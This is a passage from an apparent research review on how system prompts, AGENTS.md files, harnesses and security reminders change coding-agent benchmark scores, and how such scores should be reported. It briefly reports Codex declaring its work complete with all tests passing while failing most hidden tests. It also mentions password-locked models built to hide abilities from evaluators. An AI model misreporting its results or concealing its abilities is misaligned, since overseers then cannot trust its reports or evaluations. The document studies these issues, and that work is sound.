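The efficiency instruction tells the agent to open additional files only when the evidence requires it and to stop as soon as the acceptance criteria pass. On the 24 tasks, it caused no apparent harm and halved the amount of reasoning by one model, GLM-5.2. Weinberger and Hozez later tried it on a task with a deliberately ambiguous description, whose missing requirements were in another file in the repository. With the instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 failed the hidden tests in three of five runs, compared with none of five at baseline. In the failed runs, it passed the visible tests but never read the requirements file.

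Five runs per prompt is very few. If the instruction had no effect, all three failures would still occur in the runs with the instruction one time in twelve. The unread file makes the result more convincing than the count alone would be, because skipping it is what the instruction encourages.

Extra work can help when tasks are hard enough. Weinberger and Hozez varied the model's effort setting on 25 difficult tasks from SWE-bench Verified without changing the prompt. Raising the setting from low to high increased the number of tasks Claude Sonnet 5 solved from 12 to 19 and its cost per solved task from $1.76 to $2.32. Claude Opus 5 went from 17 solved tasks to 18, and its cost per solved task rose from $0.75 to $1.89. Sonnet's seven additional tasks therefore cost about $3.30 each, while Opus's one additional task cost about $21. The experiment tested a setting rather than an instruction,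 but it shows why results from tasks that agents nearly always solve may not apply to harder ones.

### Changing only the system prompt

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the effect of one line added to Claude Code's system prompt on April 16, 2026. The line limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

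Anthropic does not name the evaluation or give a margin of error. One bad result among many evaluations could be chance, though the drop in both models makes that less likely. The company considers Opus 4.7's wordiness useful on hard problems, which would explain why a length limit hurt.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, changed a larger part of the system prompt for SWE-agent. The prompt normally gives the agent a four-step plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. They ran four models on 497 SWE-bench Verified tasks with this plan, without it, and with six variations of it.

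Every model solved fewer tasks without the plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini lost only a few tasks, probably because they largely followed the same steps anyway, while DeepSeek-R1 lost many. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models solve more tasks. However, the plan also hindered agents on some tasks. When an agent wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, it could spend the rest of the run trying to pass that test. GPT-5 mini solved 34 tasks only without the plan, but only four of these showed the same pattern consistently in repeated runs.

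Liu, Dehghan and colleagues conclude that a bad plan is worse than none. The DeepSeek-R1 results only weakly support this, because the model's failures often had little to do with planning. When they removed the reproduction step from the plan, the model wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 runs, which the harness eventually ended. Even a request to summarise the changes before submitting led to the same fault in 413 runs. These failures resemble the extraction errors on single-function benchmarks, but here the malformed text stops the agent from working at all.

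Models also differ in how much they test without being told to. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. This comparison can't show whether testing helps, because the models differ in many other ways, so the study reran four models with prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files.

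Agents started or stopped writing tests as requested on 37% to 93% of the tasks, depending on the model. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was significant. But the number of model calls or tokens used changed substantially for three of the four models. The original runs came from a public leaderboard, and three of the four models had used slightly older versions of the harness, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

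### Instruction files in the repository

Many developers keep standing instructions for agents in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness gives to the model along with each task. The file usually describes the structure of the code, the commands for building and testing it, and local conventions. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with three coding agents and four models. For 300 SWE-bench tasks, the agents generated the files. The other 138 tasks were new and came from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written their own files. The table covers the new tasks. The costs per solved task are the published average costs divided by the success rates.

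| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2%, $1.57 | 65.2%, $2.04 | 70.3%, $1.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2%, $0.58 | 68.1%, $0.84 | 68.1%, $0.79 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3%, $0.33 | 50.7%, $0.39 | 55.8%, $0.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7%, $0.28 | 47.1%, $0.32 | 53.6%, $0.28 |

On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 points and the generated ones lowered it by about 2, but neither change was significant. The developers' files outperformed the generated ones (p = 0.038), though this difference would not be significant after correction for the study's four comparisons. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) summarises these results as a general reduction in success, which overstates them. The evidence for an increase in cost is much clearer, with generated files making runs 20% more expensive on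 the SWE-bench tasks and 23% more expensive on the new ones.

The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files. They used the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the section on testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's average cost fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on the SWE-bench tasks, with no significant change in success. Descriptions of the code's structure did not help agents find the relevant files sooner.

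Generated files became more useful when the researchers deleted all other documentation from the repositories, with success rising by an average of 2.7 points across the three pairings they tested. Normally, these files may just repeat what the agent can read elsewhere. A prompt can matter far more when it supplies requirements the agent would otherwise lack, as the SWE-bench Pro ablation showed.

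Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear effect on success. Claude Code solved the task in 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, went from 58.8% to 56.9%. In a third version, where agents could look up wiki pages when needed, the rates were 55.6% for Claude Code and 52.9% for Codex. But the study has only 17 tasks from three repositories, and Khatri calculates that it would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time.

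A good instruction file could save a coding agent time. In one repository, the file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri found this pattern after the fact in only a handful of tasks, so it needs a larger test.

An instruction file can also change what the agent builds. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four agents worked on small purpose-built repositories with and without a file of rules. With the file, the share of hidden tests passed fell from 98.2% to 90.9%. Nearly all of the loss came from Codex, whose pass rate fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

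Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One required idempotency keys, labels that let a program recognise a repeated request so that it doesn't, for example, charge a customer twice. The other told the agent to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks did not ask for such keys. The hidden tests follow the author's reading of the second rule, which the other three agents shared. Codex's lower score may therefore reflect a different reading of the file more than worse programming. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, but it had passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, so an agent's report of success is a poor check on whether it understood its instructions.

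### A different harness is more than a different prompt

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and divides the harness into six parts. These control what the model observes, what stays in its context, how the loop runs, which actions are available, what the system stores, and how it checks the work. A system prompt can influence several of these, but so can a tool, a time limit or a rule for shortening old output. A difference in scores between two harnesses therefore does not by itself show that the prompt caused it.

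Claude Code's troubles in spring 2026 illustrate this. The model seemed to users to have become worse, and Anthropic traced their complaints to three changes: the length limit, a lower default reasoning effort, and a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions.

The harness can affect cost more than the instructions do. On matched tasks that both harnesses nearly always solved, Weinberger and Hozez found that Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as PI.DEV. Claude Code sent 16,000 to 20,000 tokens of system prompt and tool descriptions before the task, while PI.DEV sent at most about 1,600. Claude Code also took two to seven times as many turns, and about half of its actions were test runs, compared with 22% of PI.DEV's.

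The harness's effect on success ranges from large to undetectable. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compares each developer's own harness with deepagents, which works with models from different developers, on the same 80 private tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three harnesses on a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) keeps the same harness code but changes how it handles a long history.

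| Study and model | What changed | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjmandi, Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's harness or deepagents | 80 | 48.8% or 50.0% |
| Arjmandi, GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's harness or deepagents | 80 | 55.6% or 54.4% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 | Three harnesses | 642 | 96.0% to 97.7% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Inkling | Three harnesses | 642 | 84.1% to 91.6% |
| Lewis, Qwen3.6-35B | Handling of old output and stalled work, in a small context window | 169 | 25% or 43% |

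Arjmandi's near-ties are consistent with real differences, since the 95% interval for Opus runs from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better in Anthropic's harness. The average also combines opposite results. Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse on 61 repository tasks and 24 points better on 19 programming-contest tasks, although Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data. Deepagents appeared to cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus, but 58 runs on the Anthropic account had no usage record. Depending on where that missing cost belongs, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3.

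Lewis's large gain came with a context window of only 20,480 tokens. The control version kept the whole history in context and ended the run when it no longer fit. The other version shortened old tool output as the window filled, so the agent could continue. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two versions had nearly the same success rate. The version that shortened output also included a message telling the model to try something else when it kept repeating a failing command. This message is itself a prompt, and the study doesn't separate its effect from that of the freed space.

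Fan, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) came closer to separating the parts in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They varied the harness's planning, available actions and context handling while keeping its main loop the same. They tested four open models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Five ways of handling context and four window sizes gave 160 settings across the models and benchmarks, and changes to planning and the available actions brought the total to 176.

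Managing the context helped most when the window was small, mainly because it stopped runs from ending when the history overflowed. Specialised tools for reading and editing files helped models that were weak at using the command line, while models that were good at it could work effectively with the command line alone, at a much lower cost. Planning helped weaker models succeed more often but made their runs more expensive. For stronger models, it mainly saved money by reducing repeated checks after an edit.

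Even this planning result does not isolate the effect of prompt instructions. When planning was turned on, the agent received extra instructions in the system prompt, a reminder at the start, a tool for updating the plan, and the current plan at every later turn. Fan and colleagues tested these together, so the instructions could account for all of the effect or very little of it.

The harness can also change what an instruction does. Weinberger and Hozez found that asking the agent to explore the whole repository before editing multiplied its reasoning by 4.0 to 4.8 in Claude Code, but only by 1.1 to 2.4 in PI.DEV on the same tasks. Cutting the prompt to the bare objective reduced reasoning for four of five models in Claude Code, whose system prompt already explains how to work. An instruction that saves money in one harness may therefore do nothing in another, even with the same model and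 task.

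## How much does a request for secure code change a security score?

Extra advice rarely changed how often coding agents passed functional tests, but asking for secure code can change security test results a lot. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) added one sentence about security to 450 coding tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol then wrote working, secure code for 46.2% of the tasks, up from 24.7%.

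A program can do everything its user wants and still contain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java file that imports data from an uploaded archive and reads each entry as YAML. The model used the library's default YAML reader, which also creates any Java object named in the uploaded text, so an attacker can choose what the program loads. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe reader and passed both sets.

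The task description did not mention attackers, and ordinary prompts rarely do. This omission leaves the task underspecified, although we expect a competent developer to handle uploaded files carefully without a reminder.

A security score alone is of little use, because a program that does nothing passes every security test. The joint score, which is the share of all tasks for which the code passes both the functional and the security tests, is more informative.

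### From silence to a named weakness

A prompt can leave security out, include a general reminder about it, or name the weakness that the tests cover. These names usually come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw.

Wu and colleagues compared prompts that didn't mention security with prompts that included a general reminder to write code that meets the functional requirements and is "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". They built their tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, each in three sizes, from a single function to a large part of a repository. They tested security by attacking the running program.

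| Model | Working, no reminder | Working, with reminder | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The joint gains of the first three models are too large to be due to chance. The margin of error is only about 10 points, even if we count the three versions of each vulnerability as one observation and ignore the pairing. Some of the researchers work on Qwen, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests, but its gain was no larger than those of GPT-5.6-Sol and GLM-5.3.

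The reminder helped with some flaws much more than others. These three models reached joint scores of about 50% on memory errors, unsafe file paths and unsafe loading of data. Their scores stayed near zero on information exposure and on server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server contact an address it should not. Wu and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that models lack security knowledge. But to avoid these two flaws, the code also needs a policy on which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse, and the description doesn't provide one. A prompt that named the weakness would help distinguish between these explanations, but the study did not include one.

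Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) named weaknesses in their prompts in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* In each of their 186 tasks, an agent has to add a feature that human developers had once implemented insecurely. They ran SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet under three different instructions. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Instruction | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
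| General reminder | 106 (57.0%) | 22 (11.8%) |
| Agent first picks likely weaknesses from a list | 93 (50.0%) | 27 (14.5%) |
| Prompt names the actual weakness | 103 (55.4%) | 28 (15.1%) |

Naming the weakness raised the number of secure solutions by only six. On the mid-p test, that gain would be significant only if the agent lost no more than one of its original 22 secure solutions. The security company Endor Labs reports that the benchmark's scoring software passed a solution that had failed its only security test, because it counted failures without checking which tests had failed. This is a vendor's account, but a few such errors would matter when the gains are so small. The benchmark's developers have since released a strengthened dataset.

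The task descriptions don't mention security, but Zhao and colleagues included a general reminder about it in all their main runs, so the agent's 11.8% was measured with that reminder. Its score without any request for security is unknown.

Naming a weakness also helps more when it is relevant to the task. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared guidance matched to each task with guidance about random weaknesses as a placebo. Qwen3-8B's rate of safe code was 94.4% with matched guidance and 14.1% with random guidance in C++, and 95.8% and 66.9% in Java. Relevant guidance clearly helped, though irrelevant warnings may also have lowered the rate of safe code.

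### Does safer code work less often?

The one-sentence reminder did not clearly lower functional scores. The four models' scores changed by between −3.2 and +2.5 points, and fell by less than half a point on average. The reminder also asked for working code, which may have helped.

Longer security instructions may lower functional scores more than shorter ones. Zhao and colleagues report a 7-point drop in functional score, but only when the agent had to choose weaknesses from a long list. It picked about seven per task, although the average task had only about one. Reading the list and planning around irrelevant risks could have lowered the score, and the study had no control prompt with equally long but unrelated text. When the prompt named the actual weakness, the drop was only three tasks.

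A common way of reporting security can hide such a cost. The joint score is a product:

joint score = share of code that works × share of working code that is secure

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) shows why the number of working applications matters as well as the share that are secure. It used 28 scenarios from BaxBench, a benchmark that runs attacks against web application backends written by models. Without a security reminder, 26 applications worked, and 17 of those (65%) withstood every attack. With security requirements supplied, the secure share of working applications rose to 86%, but the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. That implies that about 21 applications worked, about five fewer than without the reminder.

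These numbers are small, but the matched guidance for Qwen also came with a modest loss of function when its developers tried the method on BaxBench with a larger model, plausibly because security requirements add checks that can reject legitimate input. Cheng and Mastropaolo's rule about invalid inputs may have hurt their smallest model in the same way.

### When broken code counts as secure

Many studies of secure code generation used different problems to test whether code works and whether it is secure. To test security, they often used a static analyser, which searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Code that doesn't work can easily pass such a check.

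*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated three methods on Python tasks whose tests check both whether the code works and whether it is secure. SVEN steers a model with learned values placed before the prompt, SafeCoder trains the model further, and PromSec repeatedly repairs the code and rewrites the prompt to match.

| Method | Secure according to the analyser CodeQL | Working and secure according to the tests | Non-functional |
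|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

CodeQL passed 98.5% of PromSec's programs, but 60% of all the programs did not work, so at least 58.5% passed the security check but did not work. An optimiser guided only by a security analyser's results can succeed by deleting the risky part of a program, even if the program needs it.

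Tessa and colleagues conclude that the methods themselves damage functionality. Their joint evaluation can't establish this, because it has no results for the same models without the methods, and the models were weak to begin with. On HumanEval, one of the models used with SVEN solved 14.0% of the problems on its own and 11.7% with SVEN, a much smaller loss than the 46% of non-functional programs might suggest. (The study also reports a stricter joint score that requires every analyser to agree with the tests. It is higher than the score from the tests alone, which should be impossible, so the table uses the tests.)

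*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 generated web applications. Adding a paragraph of requirements based on guidance from OWASP, which publishes a well-known list of web security risks, cut reported findings by about a third. The effect was similar in two coding tools. But a count of findings can't show whether the applications still worked, or whether an attacker could have used the flaws that disappeared.

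### Clearer descriptions without a word about security

The wording of a task can affect the security of the generated code even when the prompt never mentions security. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, wrote four versions of each of 165 Python tasks, ranked from L0 to L3 by how clear the goal is, how complete the information is and how consistent the logic is. L0 is a precise specification from an expert engineer. L1 only sketches some edge cases, and L2 omits details such as data types, input checks and error handling. L3 is a beginner's rough request, sometimes with contradictions. The prompts are similar in length and contain no security instructions.

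Ten models wrote the functions. An automated review, guided by expert checklists, looked for vulnerabilities in the functions that met the functional requirements. The table shows the share with a vulnerability for five of the eight types of weakness, and the unweighted average of all eight.

| Type of weakness | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
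| Access control | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 31.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% | 38.0% |
| Injection and similar flaws | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |
| Calculation | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Average of all eight types | 18.6% | 21.3% | 23.0% | 33.8% |

The average rate nearly doubled, mostly between L2 and L3. Wang and colleagues also reworded every prompt in two ways that kept its meaning, and this changed the rates for individual types by at most 5.6 points. The information in the prompt therefore mattered much more than its phrasing.

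They argue that vague prompts force models to guess, and that models then choose the simplest solution over the safest. A more specific explanation for part of the effect is that the weaker prompts leave out details such as error handling. Flaws in error handling rose by about 35 points from L0 to L3, nearly as much as those in access control. An L0 prompt can therefore state part of what the review checks without calling it security. Injection flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as a command, depend less on such details, and their rate hardly changed.

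When the models were asked to review and correct their own code as a security expert, the rate of injection flaws at L0 fell from 31.3% to 14.6%, but the rate of access-control flaws at L3 fell only from 49.8% to 42.4%. The average flaw rate at L3 after this review was 27.2%, still higher than the 18.6% for clear descriptions without any review. These rates cover only working code, so they don't measure how often the models write code that both works and is secure.

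### A system prompt tuned against a scanner

General system prompts did little to improve correctness, but a prompt written for security addresses a narrower problem. *SecureForge* (2026), by Houjun Liu, Lisa Einstein, John Jang and colleagues at Stanford, describes software that automatically searches for such a prompt. A language model first writes ordinary Python requests based on 25 common security weaknesses and removes any mention of vulnerabilities. The model under test then writes code for these requests, and the static analyser Semgrep scans it. Another model reads the scan results and revises the system prompt over many rounds.

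The tuned prompts reduced the rate of flagged code by up to 48%, with little change in the share of programs that passed their unit tests. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, reports that among programs that passed, Semgrep flagged an average of 11.8% under the tuned prompts and 20.1% when the prompt simply asked for secure code.

The researchers kept only requests that had already led to flagged code, so these percentages do not describe everyday programming. They collected 500 such requests and set aside half for the evaluation. Some will have led to flagged code partly by chance, and would produce fewer flags on a second run under any prompt. Comparing several prompts on the same requests largely avoids this problem. The 48% figure is less certain because, as the paper describes it, the earlier rate came from the search for failures and the later one from new scenarios.

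The researchers also used Semgrep to select the requests, guide the tuning and compute the final score. A tuned prompt could therefore lead a model to avoid the patterns Semgrep recognises without making the code correspondingly safer against real attacks. The joint score also improved in a second test on 203 tasks from real users, which the researchers had not selected for failures. That makes selection a less likely explanation for the improvement, but the result still depends on Semgrep.

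The ordinary prompts in the comparison were also fairly weak. The "Secure" prompt, as printed in the paper, is a request for production code with debugging turned off and doesn't include the word "secure". The stronger prompt is a request for secure code that mentions a CWE scan but no particular security weakness. So the experiment provides little evidence that tuning works better than a prompt that specifies the right weakness.

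*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) estimates what a developer gains from adding a reasonable set of security requirements to a prompt. Its paired prompts are identical except for one added security section, which the researchers wrote without trying alternatives. This design is closer to ordinary practice than that of *SecureForge*, which estimates what a search over many prompts can achieve.

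### Default behaviour and ability when asked

When a prompt doesn't mention security, the security score measures how often the model adds protection without being asked. This is the relevant score for users who describe a feature and accept the code once it works. When the prompt asks for secure code, the score measures how well the model can write it on request, which matters more to a company that puts security requirements in every prompt.

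The same models can compare very differently depending on whether the prompt asks for secure code. In the results from Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 6.7 points without such a request and by 27.1 points with one. A low score without the request can mean that a model can't prevent a flaw, or that it can but doesn't by default. An explicit request helps distinguish these cases, although a single sentence and a single attempt give only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

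A prompt that names the weakness reveals part of the hidden test. The score then measures only whether the model can avoid a flaw that someone has already identified, and a developer asking for a new feature often doesn't know which flaw to name.

A prompt can contain security advice even when the task description doesn't mention security. Wu and colleagues kept the default system prompts of Claude Code and Codex, and any security advice in those prompts would affect the result. They therefore measured the default behaviour of a model in a particular harness, which could change when the harness is updated, even if the model stays the same.

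## How should a score that depends on the prompt be reported?

GPT-5.6-Sol's joint security score nearly doubled when the prompt included a security reminder. Both scores are correct, but a reader who sees only one, without the prompt, can't tell what it measures. Ordinary code benchmarks have the same problem, because a published percentage can measure any of several quantities.

### Default, average and best

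Let s(i) be a model's score under prompt i, with the problems and settings held fixed. Someone who has tested m prompts can report any of these:

| Quantity | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Default score | s(d), where d is a stated default prompt | How well does the model do when used in this particular way? |
| Average | A = (s(1) + … + s(m)) / m | How well does it do under a typical reasonable prompt? |
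| Spread | √(Σ(s(i) − A)² / (m − 1)) | How much do scores vary across these prompts? |
| Best score | The largest s(i) | How well can it do after a search for a good prompt? |

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) recommend the average score across prompts for developers presenting a new model, and the best score for people building one application around one fixed prompt.

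The Java results from Cheng and Mastropaolo show how much a model's default, average and best scores can differ. If we take their shortest system prompt as the default, the 32B Qwen model without worked examples had a default score of 37.4%, an average of 39.7% over the five prompts, a spread of 2.4 points and a best score of 42.6%. With three fixed examples, the default score was 7.0%, the average 20.8%, the spread 9.2 points and the best score 29.6%. A paper that reported only one score for this second setup could truthfully give either 7.0% or 29.6% for the same model on the same problems.

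The average depends on which prompts are in the set, so the set has to be public, and every prompt in it has to ask for the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations rightly warns that small changes in wording can move scores a lot, but its example compares two different questions, one about explosive devices and one about homemade fireworks.

Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, which multiplies the best score by 1 − (best − average). On one rhyming task, the open model Falcon-7B had a best score of 74% and an average of 17%, so its combined score was 0.74 × 0.43, or 32%. A model that scored 32% under every prompt would get the same combined score, although the two models would suit very different users. It seems better to report the best and average scores separately.

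### A low score is weak evidence of inability

GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open base model, scored 72.4% on a set of easy science questions when the software compared the probabilities of the full answers. When the prompt listed the options with letters and the software compared the probabilities of the letters, the model scored 26.5%, about what guessing would give. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) report that the model failed to follow the lettered format. They point out that if that format had been standard at the time, researchers might have blamed the training data and spent months on the wrong problem.

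This kind of mistake is serious for evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, so they have published guidance on elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends a proper baseline, a pilot study and a thorough search through prompting techniques. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. *The Elicitation Game* tests elicitation techniques on models that researchers trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, so these models would, by design, score low with an ordinary template.

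The evaluation group METR (2024) sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure has a simple fix that works on almost any task, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept. Trade-offs fall in between, such as an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. METR recommends that evaluators first improve the prompts and tools on development tasks, then run separate test tasks. They may still correct spurious failures on the test tasks, or even count them as successes, but they must not fix the real failures that remain. METR calls this advice informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

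For code, a correct function that the harness fails to find would be a spurious failure, and a wrong algorithm would be a real one. Correcting for spurious failures almost always raises the score. The corrected score is useful to a safety evaluator who wants to know what a determined user could achieve, but it no longer describes what an ordinary user gets from the default prompt. A company advertising its model would also have an incentive to count more failures as spurious.

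### Why the best of twelve prompts looks too good

Suppose that twelve prompts are equally good and that the model would solve 90% of problems like HumanEval's under any of them. On 164 problems, each measured score has a standard error of 2.34 points, so some prompts will score above 90% by luck. The highest of twelve independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The winner would therefore look about

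1.63 × 2.34 = 3.8 points

too good. With 20 prompts the excess is about 4.4 points, and with 100 it is nearly 6.

Real prompts share the same problems, which cancels some of this luck, as in a paired comparison. We can estimate the excess that remains from the number of problems D on which two equally good prompts disagree:

excess ≈ 1.63 × √(D/2) / n

Two prompts that each score 90%, with independent results, would disagree on about 30 of the 164 problems, and the winning prompt's score would again be 3.8 points too high. İşcan's two prompts, which both scored 56.7%, disagreed on 24 problems, where independent ones would have disagreed on about 80. If the same proportion held at 90%, the prompts would disagree on about 9 problems and the winner's score would still be 2.1 points too high. That is more than the difference in score between HumanEval's original layout and any of the three converted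 layouts in the experiment by Thureck and colleagues.

*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the best prompt changes when the sample of test questions changes. Three small open models answered mathematics and general-knowledge questions under 20 prompts per task, on five random samples at each of three sizes (50, 100 and 200 questions). With Phi-3-mini and 200 mathematics questions, the rankings of the 20 prompts had an average correlation of 0.91 between samples, yet two samples agreed on the best prompt only 20% of the time. With Mistral-7B and 200 general-knowledge questions, each of the five samples had a different best prompt.

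Bad prompts were easy to identify, but the good ones scored nearly the same. This matters little to users, since any of the good prompts will do, but showing that one of them is the best would take much more data.

Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower bound, which is the prompt's mean score minus a penalty for variation between samples. Across both tasks, this did better than choosing the highest mean in six settings, worse in four and the same in eight, so the evidence for it is weak. Two of the four worse results were among the nine mathematics settings, although Du and colleagues write that the method never did worse on mathematics.

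The reliable remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of problems and score it on another, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise. On a small benchmark, this makes the score less precise. Using 64 of HumanEval's 164 problems to choose the prompt leaves only 100 for the score, which raises the standard error of a 90% score from 2.3 to 3.0 points. Choosing the prompt on a different benchmark avoids that loss, though the best prompt for MBPP may not be the best for HumanEval. In either case, the experimenter has to settle on one prompt before using the test problems, because scoring several finalists on them and keeping the highest would bring the bias back.

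Preregistration helps with choices that separate data can't control, such as the main comparison and the rules for excluding runs, by fixing them in advance. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. But a preregistered plan can still be flawed, as when İşcan registered a goal that turned out to be impossible for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on HumanEval+. A pilot run of the baseline on the full benchmark would have revealed the problem.

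### Do prompts change which model wins?

Mizrahi and colleagues gave the best-known evidence that paraphrasing a prompt can change how models rank. In their main experiments, they tested up to 16 open models on 25 language tasks, with well over a hundred paraphrases of the instructions for most tasks. On one task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one paraphrase and ninth under another. For 15 of the 25 tasks, they found at least one pair of paraphrases whose model rankings disagreed more than they agreed.

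These extreme cases also have the selection problem, because they are the worst among thousands of possible pairs and each score is based on only 100 examples. Agreement across all the paraphrases is more informative. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten simplest tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the other fifteen.

Some of the disagreement probably came from scoring. Replacing a full stop with a colon raised one model's score from 4% to 65% on the simple task of writing a word without a given letter, and the change in punctuation is unlikely to have affected the model's ability to spell. The study is mainly a historical warning, because all these models date from 2023 or earlier and none of the tasks involved writing programs.

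Biderman and colleagues also write that the choice of prompt affects rankings, but the order hardly changed in their comparison of five models. On the harder science questions, only two models swapped places, and they were within a point of each other under the lettered format. The gaps between models changed much more than their order. Mistral-7B led Llama-2-7B by 6.6 points in one format and by 29.6 in the other.

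*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* found that the ranking of two models reversed with a change of prompt. With only the function in the prompt, o3-mini trailed GPT-4o-mini by 14 points. When the prompt asked for the code inside JSON or XML, o3-mini's average was well above GPT-4o-mini's average with any persona. A leaderboard based only on the bare prompt would have put o3-mini, the stronger model, well behind.

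### When a published score does not replicate

Rerunning a named model on a familiar benchmark may not reproduce its published score. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models*, ran 14 models on HumanEval ten times each. For the ten models with a published pass@1, the measured score was on average 84% of the published one. GPT-3.5 came closest, with 58.1% against a published 60.3%, and the smallest WizardCoder was furthest below, with 42.2% against a published 55.5%.

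Wen and colleagues consider this a successful replication because the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.989. Even so, four of the 45 pairs of models changed order. For example, the 13B WizardCoder led GPT-3.5 by 3.7 points in the published figures but trailed it by 6.0 in the replication.

The prompt is only one possible cause of these gaps. Wen and colleagues suspect numerical precision, but the differences between number formats described earlier were much smaller than most of the gaps. Decoding is a more likely cause for some models. The replication's scores varied between runs, which suggests that it used sampling. Liu and colleagues had already found that the 34B WizardCoder, which fell from 73.2% to 59.1% in the replication, did much worse with sampling than with greedy decoding. Sampling can't explain Phind-CodeLlama's loss of about ten points, because it made almost no difference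 to that model in the earlier test.

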